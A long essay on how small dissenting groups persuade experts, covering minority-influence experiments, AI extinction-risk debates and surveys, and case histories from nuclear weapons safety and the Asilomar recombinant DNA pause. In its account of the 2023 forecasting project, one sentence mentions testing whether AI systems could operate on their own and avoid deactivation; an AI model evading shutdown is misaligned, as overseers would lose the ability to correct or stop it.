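Dissenters seem to persuade people more by following a steady rule that responds to the evidence than by always giving the same answer. This complicates the apparent lesson of the earlier slide experiments, that dissenters should never budge. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki compared stooges who always said "green" with stooges who said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones, or the reverse. The volunteers thought the second kind more confident and better at seeing colours, and said "green" more often after hearing them. A dissenting group that rates one danger at 20% and another at 0.1%, and can explain why, is closer to the second kind of stooge than one that raises the alarm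 about everything.

Gabriel Mugny ran experiments on political questions instead of colours. His volunteers read texts from ecologist, antimilitarist and xenophobic groups. In one version, slogans declared the group "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme. In another, the group was "rather" in favour of some of these positions. Readers thought both versions equally consistent. The softer version generally won more direct agreement and about as much indirect agreement. The rigid version did especially badly in some studies where readers could attribute its rigidity to the group members' psychology. A few studies found that a rigid minority that seemed dogmatic pushed people away from its position.

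One of Mugny's results seems particularly discouraging for people who warn of catastrophes. He used a task like Solomon Asch's, in which volunteers judge the lengths of lines while others give wrong answers. The minority had its usual influence, with no direct effect and some indirect effect. When he repeated the study after telling volunteers that the task involved optical illusions, the minority had neither effect and the majority had both. Once people have a ready explanation of how somebody could be honestly mistaken, they apply it to the smaller side. Critics of dissenting groups can usually offer such an explanation, for example that the members have talked only to each other for years.

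### Does it matter how many dissenters there are?

Moscovici thought a minority works by looking committed, so that adding members might even weaken it. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, disagreed. They argued that minorities and majorities influence people by the same process and differ only in how much. In their theory the influence of N people is

I = sN^t,

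where s is the influence of one person in that situation and t is less than 1, so each extra person adds less than the last. They also expect influence to grow with the status of the people exerting it and with their closeness to the target.

Latane and a colleague tested the formula on a university campus, where 1,008 people signed sheets saying whether local newspapers were adequate. Some sheets already carried signatures, all on one side. A single signature won over about 20% of those who would otherwise have signed on the other side. Influence then grew roughly as N^0.38, which implies that twelve signatures have about 2.6 times the effect of one. There was much less evidence on minorities. In the one experiment that varied only their size, six volunteers sat with one to four stooges who called blue slides "blue-green". Three stooges had more influence than one or two, and a square root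 (t = 0.5) fitted the results slightly better than a straight line.

If influence grows with the square root of a group's size, five dissenters facing 500 specialists of equal standing would have a tenth of the specialists' influence, despite being only 1% of their number (√5 is 10% of √500). Doubling the group to ten would add only about 41% to its influence, which is an argument for founding a group and against enlarging it. But the curve itself may be wrong. Bond later found that, outside studies with very specific features, curves fit the data no better than straight lines. On a straight line, the five dissenters would have a hundredth of the specialists' influence.

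### Wrong and still useful

In the formal models, dissenters are useful mainly for the evidence they produce. Charlan Nemeth proposed that they also improve the thinking of people who never agree with them. In an experiment that she and Wachtler published in 1983, groups of six people looked for a simple figure hidden inside six more complicated ones. Three of the complicated figures contained it, one of them fairly obviously. Some members of each group were stooges, who named the obvious figure and one of the difficult ones. For half the groups, their difficult answer was wrong. When four of the six people were stooges, the volunteers tended to copy both answers. When only two were, the volunteers copied less and found more correct figures that nobody had pointed out, whether the stooges' difficult answer was right or wrong.

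Nemeth's explanation is that disagreeing with a majority is stressful, and stress narrows attention to what the majority said. People assume that a minority is wrong and have little to fear from it, so they are freer to consider other possibilities. If she is right, a mistaken dissenting group can have some value to a field that rejects its conclusions, because it may prompt specialists to check an assumption and find a different problem.

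Nemeth and colleagues later found that people who sincerely held a minority view improved a group's thinking more than devil's advocates, who were appointed to argue the other side. This favours listening to real dissenters over assigning the role to a member of staff, though the tasks were again short exercises.

### The committed quarter

The experiments so far measure how many people a minority wins over. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested when a minority can overturn a group's habits. Players met online in changing pairs, and each pair tried to agree on a name for a picture. After the group had settled on a name, a committed minority began using the same alternative name every time. When they made up about a quarter of the group, the rest switched to their name. Smaller minorities generally failed.

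A toy model shows why a threshold exists. Suppose that each player in a very large group uses whichever name she met in most of her last five encounters. If 15% of players are committed to the new name, about 3% of the others will hear it at least three times in five and adopt it. Their use of it persuades a few more, but the spread stops once about 6% of the others use the new name. If 25% are committed, the share of the others using the new name rises to about 10%, then 20%, then 32%, and soon everyone has switched. The threshold in this version is just under 17%, and it would be higher if players remembered more encounters, so it is not always a quarter.

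A quarter of a field can also be a lot of people. Five dissenters are a quarter of a field of twenty but 1% of a field of 500, so a typical dissenting group would have to recruit many specialists before this mechanism could help it. The choice of name is also purely a convention, since the players earn money by matching each other and no name is more correct than another. Specialists who think that spraying will control a fungus, by contrast, believe they have evidence for this, and they gain nothing by matching people they think are wrong. The result probably applies better to a field's social norms, such as whether it is respectable to discuss extinction at a conference, than to its estimates of risk.

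Colour slides at least have a right answer, but a volunteer who wrongly calls one green loses nothing. A minister who changes her mind has to find the money, persuade a department that has its own plans, and perhaps face industry lobbying, so she may be completely convinced and still unable to act. These obstacles should make minorities less effective outside the laboratory, although large stakes could also make people listen more carefully than a student does during an hour of slides.

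### Months of argument about extinction

The closest tests have people argue about catastrophic risks themselves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists argued for months with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' views closer.

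The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks to read, talk and look for the source of their disagreement. The concerned participants were all specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

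The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had less to do with the concerned group's change than it seems. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

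The institute found moderate evidence against explaining the stalemate by participants being lazy, unqualified or talking past each other, since they put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Their main disagreement was not about the next few years either. Participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether an AI-testing organisation, since renamed METR, would find systems that could operate on their own and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

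The two groups disagreed partly about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included very low human well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The rest of the disagreement seemed to come from deeper assumptions, which eight weeks of discussion is unlikely to change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

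Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This fits the naming game, because it means a few early converts among the sceptics could matter more than another good argument from the other side.

These results may not generalise far. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than an ordinary official would be. Each side had 11 people, so neither was a minority in the experiment. People may also be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

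### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Coauthor Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. His coauthor, Greg Kestin, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

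Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
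| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 60% is nine people and the 20% is two. One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern across the whole table is more convincing than either end, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just found the talk eye-opening may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, or a talk by someone who thinks the risk is small. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a confident speaker and then answering the same question again. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to please the speaker. It ended with the event, so nobody knows whether the nine newcomers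 held the same view a month later.

Soares was also hardly a dissenter in that room. His audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A better test of a dissenting group would give the same talk to people who had come to hear about something else.

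## Case histories from nuclear weapons

A talk or an experiment ends before anyone who changed their mind has to act on it, but some warnings about nuclear weapons continued for decades. Letters, cables and official files from those years show who listened and what they did next.

Admirers of dissenting groups are fond of Leo Szilárd. In 2015 MIRI published a study by Katja Grace of whether he foresaw the danger of nuclear weapons and reduced it. MIRI had a reason to hope he did, since it was itself a small group warning about a technology that did not exist yet. The study's findings are mostly discouraging, which makes them easier to trust. However, MIRI's *New report*, the announcement that summarises them, cautions that nobody had vetted them separately.

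### The secret patent

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, just after Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, and each of those could do the same to another atom, the reactions would multiply and release an enormous amount of energy. Szilárd applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

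Grace could not establish whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but it did neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, favours the second explanation because officials would have to read a secret military patent closely. Those officials showed no interest in funding Szilard.

Wellerstein doesn't think the officials were foolish. The patent relied on a nuclear reaction that nobody had found, and the mechanisms Szilárd had in mind would not have worked, as physicists told him in 1935. In effect, he was claiming that if such a reaction existed, it could power a bomb. He was right about the bomb, because chemists in Berlin found such a reaction in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons can split uranium.

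Szilárd's five-year lead then shrank to about a week. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction almost as soon as they heard about fission. Szilárd's remaining advantage over them was that he had a plan for dealing with it.

### Keeping the physics secret

Szilárd wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilárd first approached Fermi, who had recently arrived at Columbia University and answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, and to Szilárd it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

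Fermi nevertheless gave way in March 1939. After the Columbia group had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, he met Szilárd and Edward Teller, who outvoted him two to one, and he asked the journal to delay the papers. Szilárd's friends then won over leading physicists in Britain, a laboratory in Washington and a somewhat reluctant Niels Bohr. Joliot-Curie and his team in Paris were the main people who had not yet agreed.

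Szilárd had written to Joliot-Curie in February, but only to say that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and published. When a proper proposal arrived at the end of March, they had just read a news release that wrongly implied Americans had already announced the same result. They also disliked secrecy on principle, feared losing credit and funding, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible to them.

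On 22 April, Joliot-Curie published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since several laboratories had agreed to wait but a single laboratory could still make the result public.

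The campaign did better in 1940, when Germany was overrunning France and more physicists were willing to keep quiet. Gregory Breit, who had talked at length with Szilárd, set up a committee to screen American papers on fission. Even so, withholding a paper did not always withhold the discovery:

| Finding | What physicists did with it | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission (Paris, April 1939) | Published it | Official research began in Britain and Germany |
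| How a reactor could work (Szilárd, February 1940) | Withheld it | French, German and Soviet physicists reached similar conclusions |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons (Columbia, spring 1940) | Withheld it | German physicists measured this wrongly and gave up on carbon |
| A route to plutonium (Louis Turner, May 1940) | Withheld it | German physicists saw that plutonium could be used in a bomb by July |
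| Neptunium, the step before plutonium (Berkeley, June 1940) | Published it | Soviet scientists overlooked it for three years |

Carbon is the best candidate for a success. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful. The Germans ruled it out and so depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of and whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

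Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when prominent names disappeared from American journals. Wellerstein still regards the secrecy campaign as Szilárd's most important contribution, because the screening of papers, which the people who started it expected to be temporary, grew into the Manhattan Project's system of secrecy.

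### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd's most famous act was to get Albert Einstein to sign a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. According to the official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a Columbia physicist had already telephoned the Navy in March, and Fermi had met its representatives. But the letter led Roosevelt to appoint the Advisory Committee on Uranium.

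The Uranium Committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, did little beyond paying for some experiments. By 1941 American science administrators had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. British scientists had concluded the opposite and sent a report saying so, which Briggs filed away. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade Ernest Lawrence and Vannevar Bush that the British were right. They took control of the work away from the committee. Ord puts spending at $15 million in the programme's first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

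Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter made much difference to when the United States got the bomb. Without it, another part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee, and the committee did not produce the Manhattan Project. Ord credits Szilárd with the largest role in getting the US government involved, and adds that the letter secured some money for early experiments. These accounts are compatible, because Szilárd could have been mainly responsible for the committee even if it had little effect on when the bomb was built.

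The British programme is a better example of a few people changing the outcome. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Their estimate was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but earlier estimates had been in tons. Their memorandum led the government to set up the committee whose report Oliphant later championed. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished a bomb during the war without the British.

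Even here, it is hard to know whom to credit. Ord traces the British programme to Frisch and Peierls, Bostrom and colleagues trace it to Joseph Rotblat, and Weart describes George Thomson warning the government after reading Joliot-Curie's paper. If there were three separate warnings in the same country within about a year, removing any one of them might have changed little.

### Did he help start the race he feared?

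The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the main achievement of the Manhattan Project scientists was to bring forward a weapon that endangered everyone. They believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a project on that scale. Einstein came to regret his own part, and said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Critics make a similar charge against AI companies founded out of concern about AI.

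Ord points out that Germany started with more political commitment than the United States, and that it later spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But it lacked physicists, because about half the nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. Given what the refugees knew in 1939, it was reasonable to worry about Hitler having the only atomic bomb.

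Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British, who built their programmes largely out of fear of a German bomb, seem to have spied very little on the German project until after D-Day. Failing to check was less reasonable than the fear itself, since good intelligence in 1943 would have cost almost nothing compared with the Manhattan Project. By 1944, when it was clear that Germany was losing, few people in the laboratories asked whether they should carry on. CERN Courier names Rotblat as a notable exception.

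The Soviet Union also benefited from the Allied programme. Its spies copied thousands of pages of the work, and historians often estimate that this sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years. In this respect, the programme as a whole clearly backfired. Szilárd's share of both the blame and the credit depends on how much his letter affected the programme's timetable. If it had little effect, sending it neither saved the world from a Nazi bomb nor began the arms race.

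### The scientists of 1945

By 1944 some of the bomb's makers were more worried about what would come after the war. Bohr hoped to prevent an arms race by having the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Churchill was hostile to the idea. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he signed a secret agreement with Churchill to tell nobody and to put Bohr under surveillance. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of how this and similar efforts turned out.

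In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. A panel of four other physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, considered the idea and reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Officials who preferred to use the bomb could therefore do so on expert advice.

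In July Szilárd wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which 69 colleagues also signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first learned the terms of surrender and refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition eventually reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who disliked Szilárd and held on to it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

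Most of these scientists were famous, worked on the project, or both, but they still could not get decision-makers to listen. Burja and Lerangis conclude that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco accepts a weaker claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. A reader of the review replies that the job was very hard, and that generals saw the physicists as experts on building the bomb and had no reason to defer to them about using it. Luck also played a part. In April 1945, Szilárd had a memorandum ready for Roosevelt and was finally confident of getting it to him when a colleague told him that the president had died.

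The scientists were right that an arms race was coming. It is much less clear that they could have prevented it, since Soviet spies already had the secrets that Bohr proposed to share. Teller argued at the time that using the bomb in war might help people see how terrible it was. If he was right, a later and larger nuclear war could have been more likely had the scientists succeeded in July 1945. Nobody has a good way to estimate that.

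### Near misses

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Many at the time concluded that the safety devices had worked. But the physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch in one of the bombs had prevented a full explosion, and switches of that kind had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents. Weapons engineers still argue over how close the bomb came to a full explosion.

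During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, its exhausted captain wanted to arm the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. That account comes mainly from one crew member, who gave it decades later, and other Soviet submariners have disputed whether the captain ever ordered the torpedo armed.

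In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. He could not launch anything himself, and some historians doubt that the Soviet leadership would have retaliated without radar confirmation.

These cases show that official assurances were too confident. In 1958, three years before Goldsboro, officials told President Eisenhower that the chance of a nuclear explosion in a plane crash was "essentially zero". The cases also suggest that one person can matter a great deal at the moment of decision. But Arkhipov and Petrov mattered because they were on duty and had authority over the next step. Neither had to persuade a sceptical profession, so their cases are not evidence about research groups.

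### A study of accidents, and a lock

One group did study the danger before Goldsboro. In 1958 the sociologist Fred Iklé led a study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served mainly the US Air Force, and his coauthors were a psychiatrist and a statistician. They argued that the absence of such explosions so far was weak reassurance, because the arsenal was growing quickly and spending more time in the air. They recommended that no one be able to arm a weapon alone, that the military screen weapons handlers for mental illness, and that weapons have coded locks.

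The Air Force, RAND's main client, listened and soon introduced a two-person rule. The history of the locks is more complicated. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and were alarmed at how little control Americans had over their own weapons on allied aircraft. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, produced a prototype lock. One of them later recalled the military's reaction as "we don't have a problem that goes with it". Kennedy overruled the objections in June 1962 and ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe.

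The documents show that Iklé's group recommended the locks four years before a president ordered them, but not that the recommendation caused the order. The order followed most directly from what the members of Congress had seen. The study probably helped by making the idea familiar, though Iklé's group deserves more credit for the two-person rule than for the locks. The locks could stop a rogue officer from arming a bomb, but they gave little protection against accidents like the one at Goldsboro, because a code doesn't stop a fire from sending current down the wrong wire.

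The Strategic Air Command, which flew the American bombers, resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. It had some reason to, since batteries in the early locks ran down without warning and left the weapons unusable. A safety device on one submarine warhead also worked so badly that the Navy had to replace every warhead of that type.

### Two decades at Sandia

Sandia's engineers began working on the problem of fire and impact after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium over the ice. New standards that year required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any single accident. Bill Stevens, whom Sandia put in charge of nuclear safety, soon realized that nobody could show the existing weapons met these standards.

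The older promise had been a risk of one in a million, but it was unclear whether that applied to each weapon or to the whole arsenal. Stevens calculated that if it applied to each weapon, 10,000 weapons gave a national risk of about one in 100. The accident record could not establish the actual risk either. Twenty-three weapons had been through fires without a nuclear explosion, but even if each fire had a 12% chance of causing one, there was about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 23 would explode.

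Stevens's colleague Stan Spray therefore burned and crushed components to see what they would do. Charred circuit boards, which are meant to insulate, began to conduct electricity. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit sometimes flowed back and reconnected it. The engineers' answer was a design that behaves predictably without anyone having to predict the accident:

1. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators.
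2. The barrier opens only for a signal so distinctive that a fire or a lightning strike could not produce it by chance.
3. Some part that the weapon needs in order to explode is built to fail before the barrier does.

The methods were available by the early 1970s, but most of the arsenal did not use them. Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports, and was horrified. In 1974 he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that the government should refit or retire many of its existing weapons. Eric Schlosser, who interviewed Peurifoy at length for *Command and Control* (2013), describes the series of studies that followed as commissioned to delay a decision. Peurifoy's group kept pressing its case and by 1990 had briefed about 5,000 people, often using Spray's burned circuit boards as props.

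It made much faster progress with new weapons. No new bomb or warhead could enter the arsenal without Peurifoy's approval, and he refused to approve any that lacked the safety devices. The first bombs with them arrived in 1976. When the Strategic Air Command finally accepted locks and the new cockpit control boxes that came with them, he quietly had a generator for the distinctive signal built into those boxes.

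Commanders preferred to spend their money on new weapons rather than refit those already in service. One official estimate put the cost of refitting the two most widely used bombs at about $360 million. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. The head of another weapons laboratory later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The Air Force kept about a thousand missiles of that type on alert.

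In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, chaired a review that supported the engineers, but military officials ignored the review too. The following year Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn raised the subject with the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, who took it to the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney. Cheney took the missiles off alert in June 1990, after congressional hearings and a series of articles in the *Washington Post*. That December, a panel of physicists under Drell reported that serious, long-known problems had gone unaddressed for years.

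On the first three questions, this is a stronger case than Szilárd's. The engineers had experiments to support them, they eventually reached people who could act, and they affected new weapons directly, because Peurifoy could withhold his signature and did. It helped that he was an insider with a specific power and remedy, whereas Szilárd spent 1939 asking for favours.

The link between the engineers' efforts and the outcome is weaker for the old missiles. By 1990 the Cold War was ending and the Air Force already planned to withdraw them, so the engineers may only have brought the decision forward by months or a few years. Moe and Spray both said that nothing would have changed without Peurifoy, but they were his friend and his colleague. Many of the records needed to check their claim are still secret.

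The effect on risk is harder still to judge. The United States recorded 31 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968 and has recorded only one since. Much of that improvement probably came from ending the constant flights of armed bombers in 1968, before Peurifoy's campaign began. Safer weapons made each remaining accident less dangerous, but no accident has set off a nuclear explosion with either the old or the new designs, so nobody can say how many explosions the new ones prevented.

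### Nuclear winter

In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a nuclear war and worried mainly about the ozone layer. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from burning cities. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a paper on that smoke in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could block most sunlight for weeks and lower temperatures inland to between −15 and −25°C. Harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

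Sagan, already famous from television, described nuclear winter in a magazine with millions of readers two months before the scientific paper appeared. Other scientists objected to the publicity and to the model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with no oceans. Three-dimensional models over the next few years predicted milder cooling, and in 1990 the TTAPS group reduced its own estimates.

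There is fair evidence that the warning about nuclear winter affected how leaders talked, but little that it accounts for any particular treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, soon after he took power, and have since fallen by more than 80%. But he was speaking long after the event, to a sympathetic interviewer, and he also credited the Chernobyl accident with changing his thinking. The Soviet economy gave him a further reason to cut military spending. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was a reason to continue with its existing policies, including missile defence.

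The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 tested part of the nuclear winter theory. Before Iraqi troops set fire to the wells, Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon. More than 600 wells burned for months. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but very little of it rose high enough to spread around the world, and the monsoon did not fail. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

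The failure is stronger evidence against Sagan's judgment than against nuclear winter. Hundreds of separate fires in a desert do not produce the single, intense column of heat that a burning city might. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 did send smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it further, as the theory requires. But the amounts were tiny compared with those in the TTAPS paper, and scientists still disagree about how much of a modern city would burn and how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere. For example, a group at Los Alamos estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot that high than Toon and his colleagues had found.

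Governments are still commissioning research into how far the TTAPS paper was right, more than forty years after it was published. The US National Academies returned to the question in 2025, at the request of Congress. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* follows the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and finds large uncertainties along it. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, over the objections of Britain, France and Russia. The panel is due to report in 2027.

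## Case histories from biosafety

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked every laboratory in the world to stop doing certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory did. Leo Szilárd had asked physicists for less in 1939 and failed. The biologists' request led to a meeting the next year at Asilomar, on the California coast, which people who want scientists to take responsibility for a new technology have cited ever since. The meeting is an awkward precedent because the danger that prompted it turned out to be close to nonexistent.

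### From one objection to a worldwide pause

Recombinant DNA joins DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with genes from a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the result back into the bacterium. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, heard about this from one of Berg's students and objected. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) reports that Berg was annoyed and disbelieving at first, but talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

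By 1973 other biologists had found a much easier way to join DNA from almost any two organisms. People at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Berg and his cosigners admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

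About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with 16 journalists present. The organisers doubted until the end that the meeting would agree on anything. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt somebody. His talk frightened many listeners, and the next day a large majority voted to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The rules required precautions that matched each experiment's estimated risk and kept a few experiments off limits.

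The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how quickly NIH then loosened them. NIH issued a milder version in 1978. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments on the standard laboratory strain of bacterium, which about 80% of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work on that strain. By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, was proposing to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisers instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for every institution that received NIH money.

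### Who was dissenting?

Berg's group hardly counts as dissenting. Its members led their field, and three of the five people who organised the Asilomar meeting won Nobel Prizes. Many of their colleagues thought the worry excessive, but nobody could dismiss the group as cranks or outsiders. They were also easier to believe because they were asking people to stop experiments that they themselves wanted to do. Szilárd had neither advantage with the physicists in Paris.

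Pollack comes closer. He had no authority over Berg and no data, and he still changed what Berg did. It is tempting to trace the whole episode back to him, but the easier method of 1973 alarmed a roomful of biologists within days, so somebody would probably have asked for a review anyway. (Pollack later said that he would probably have rationalized his concerns away if they had threatened his own work.)

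By the end of the Asilomar meeting, the dissenters were now those who opposed the rules. James Watson had signed the letter but changed his mind, and he voted against the organisers' statement, as did Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, another of the letter's signers. Some opponents argued that the new organisms posed no risk at all. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, concedes that they were right, since biologists had by then done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The minority who thought the danger small lost the vote, and NIH took about six years to adopt a position close to theirs.

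### Precaution or false alarm

The warning was a false alarm, but few of the people who gave it had claimed that disaster was likely, and a precaution can be worth taking even when the danger is probably not real.

Experts still dispute whether biologists in 1975 should have realized how small the danger from recombinant DNA was. Biologists already knew that mutant organisms tend to be weak, and the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the engineered ones. They learned only later how often genes move between species in nature, and that discovery did much to calm people.

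It is also unclear how much harm the rules would have prevented. Many of them relied on a weakened bacterium, and NIH required that only about one in 100 million of its cells survive outside the laboratory. The bacterium was hardier than its designers believed. Grace adds that precautions that halve the number of escapes are very valuable if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would end civilization and one happens every month, they delay that end by about a month.

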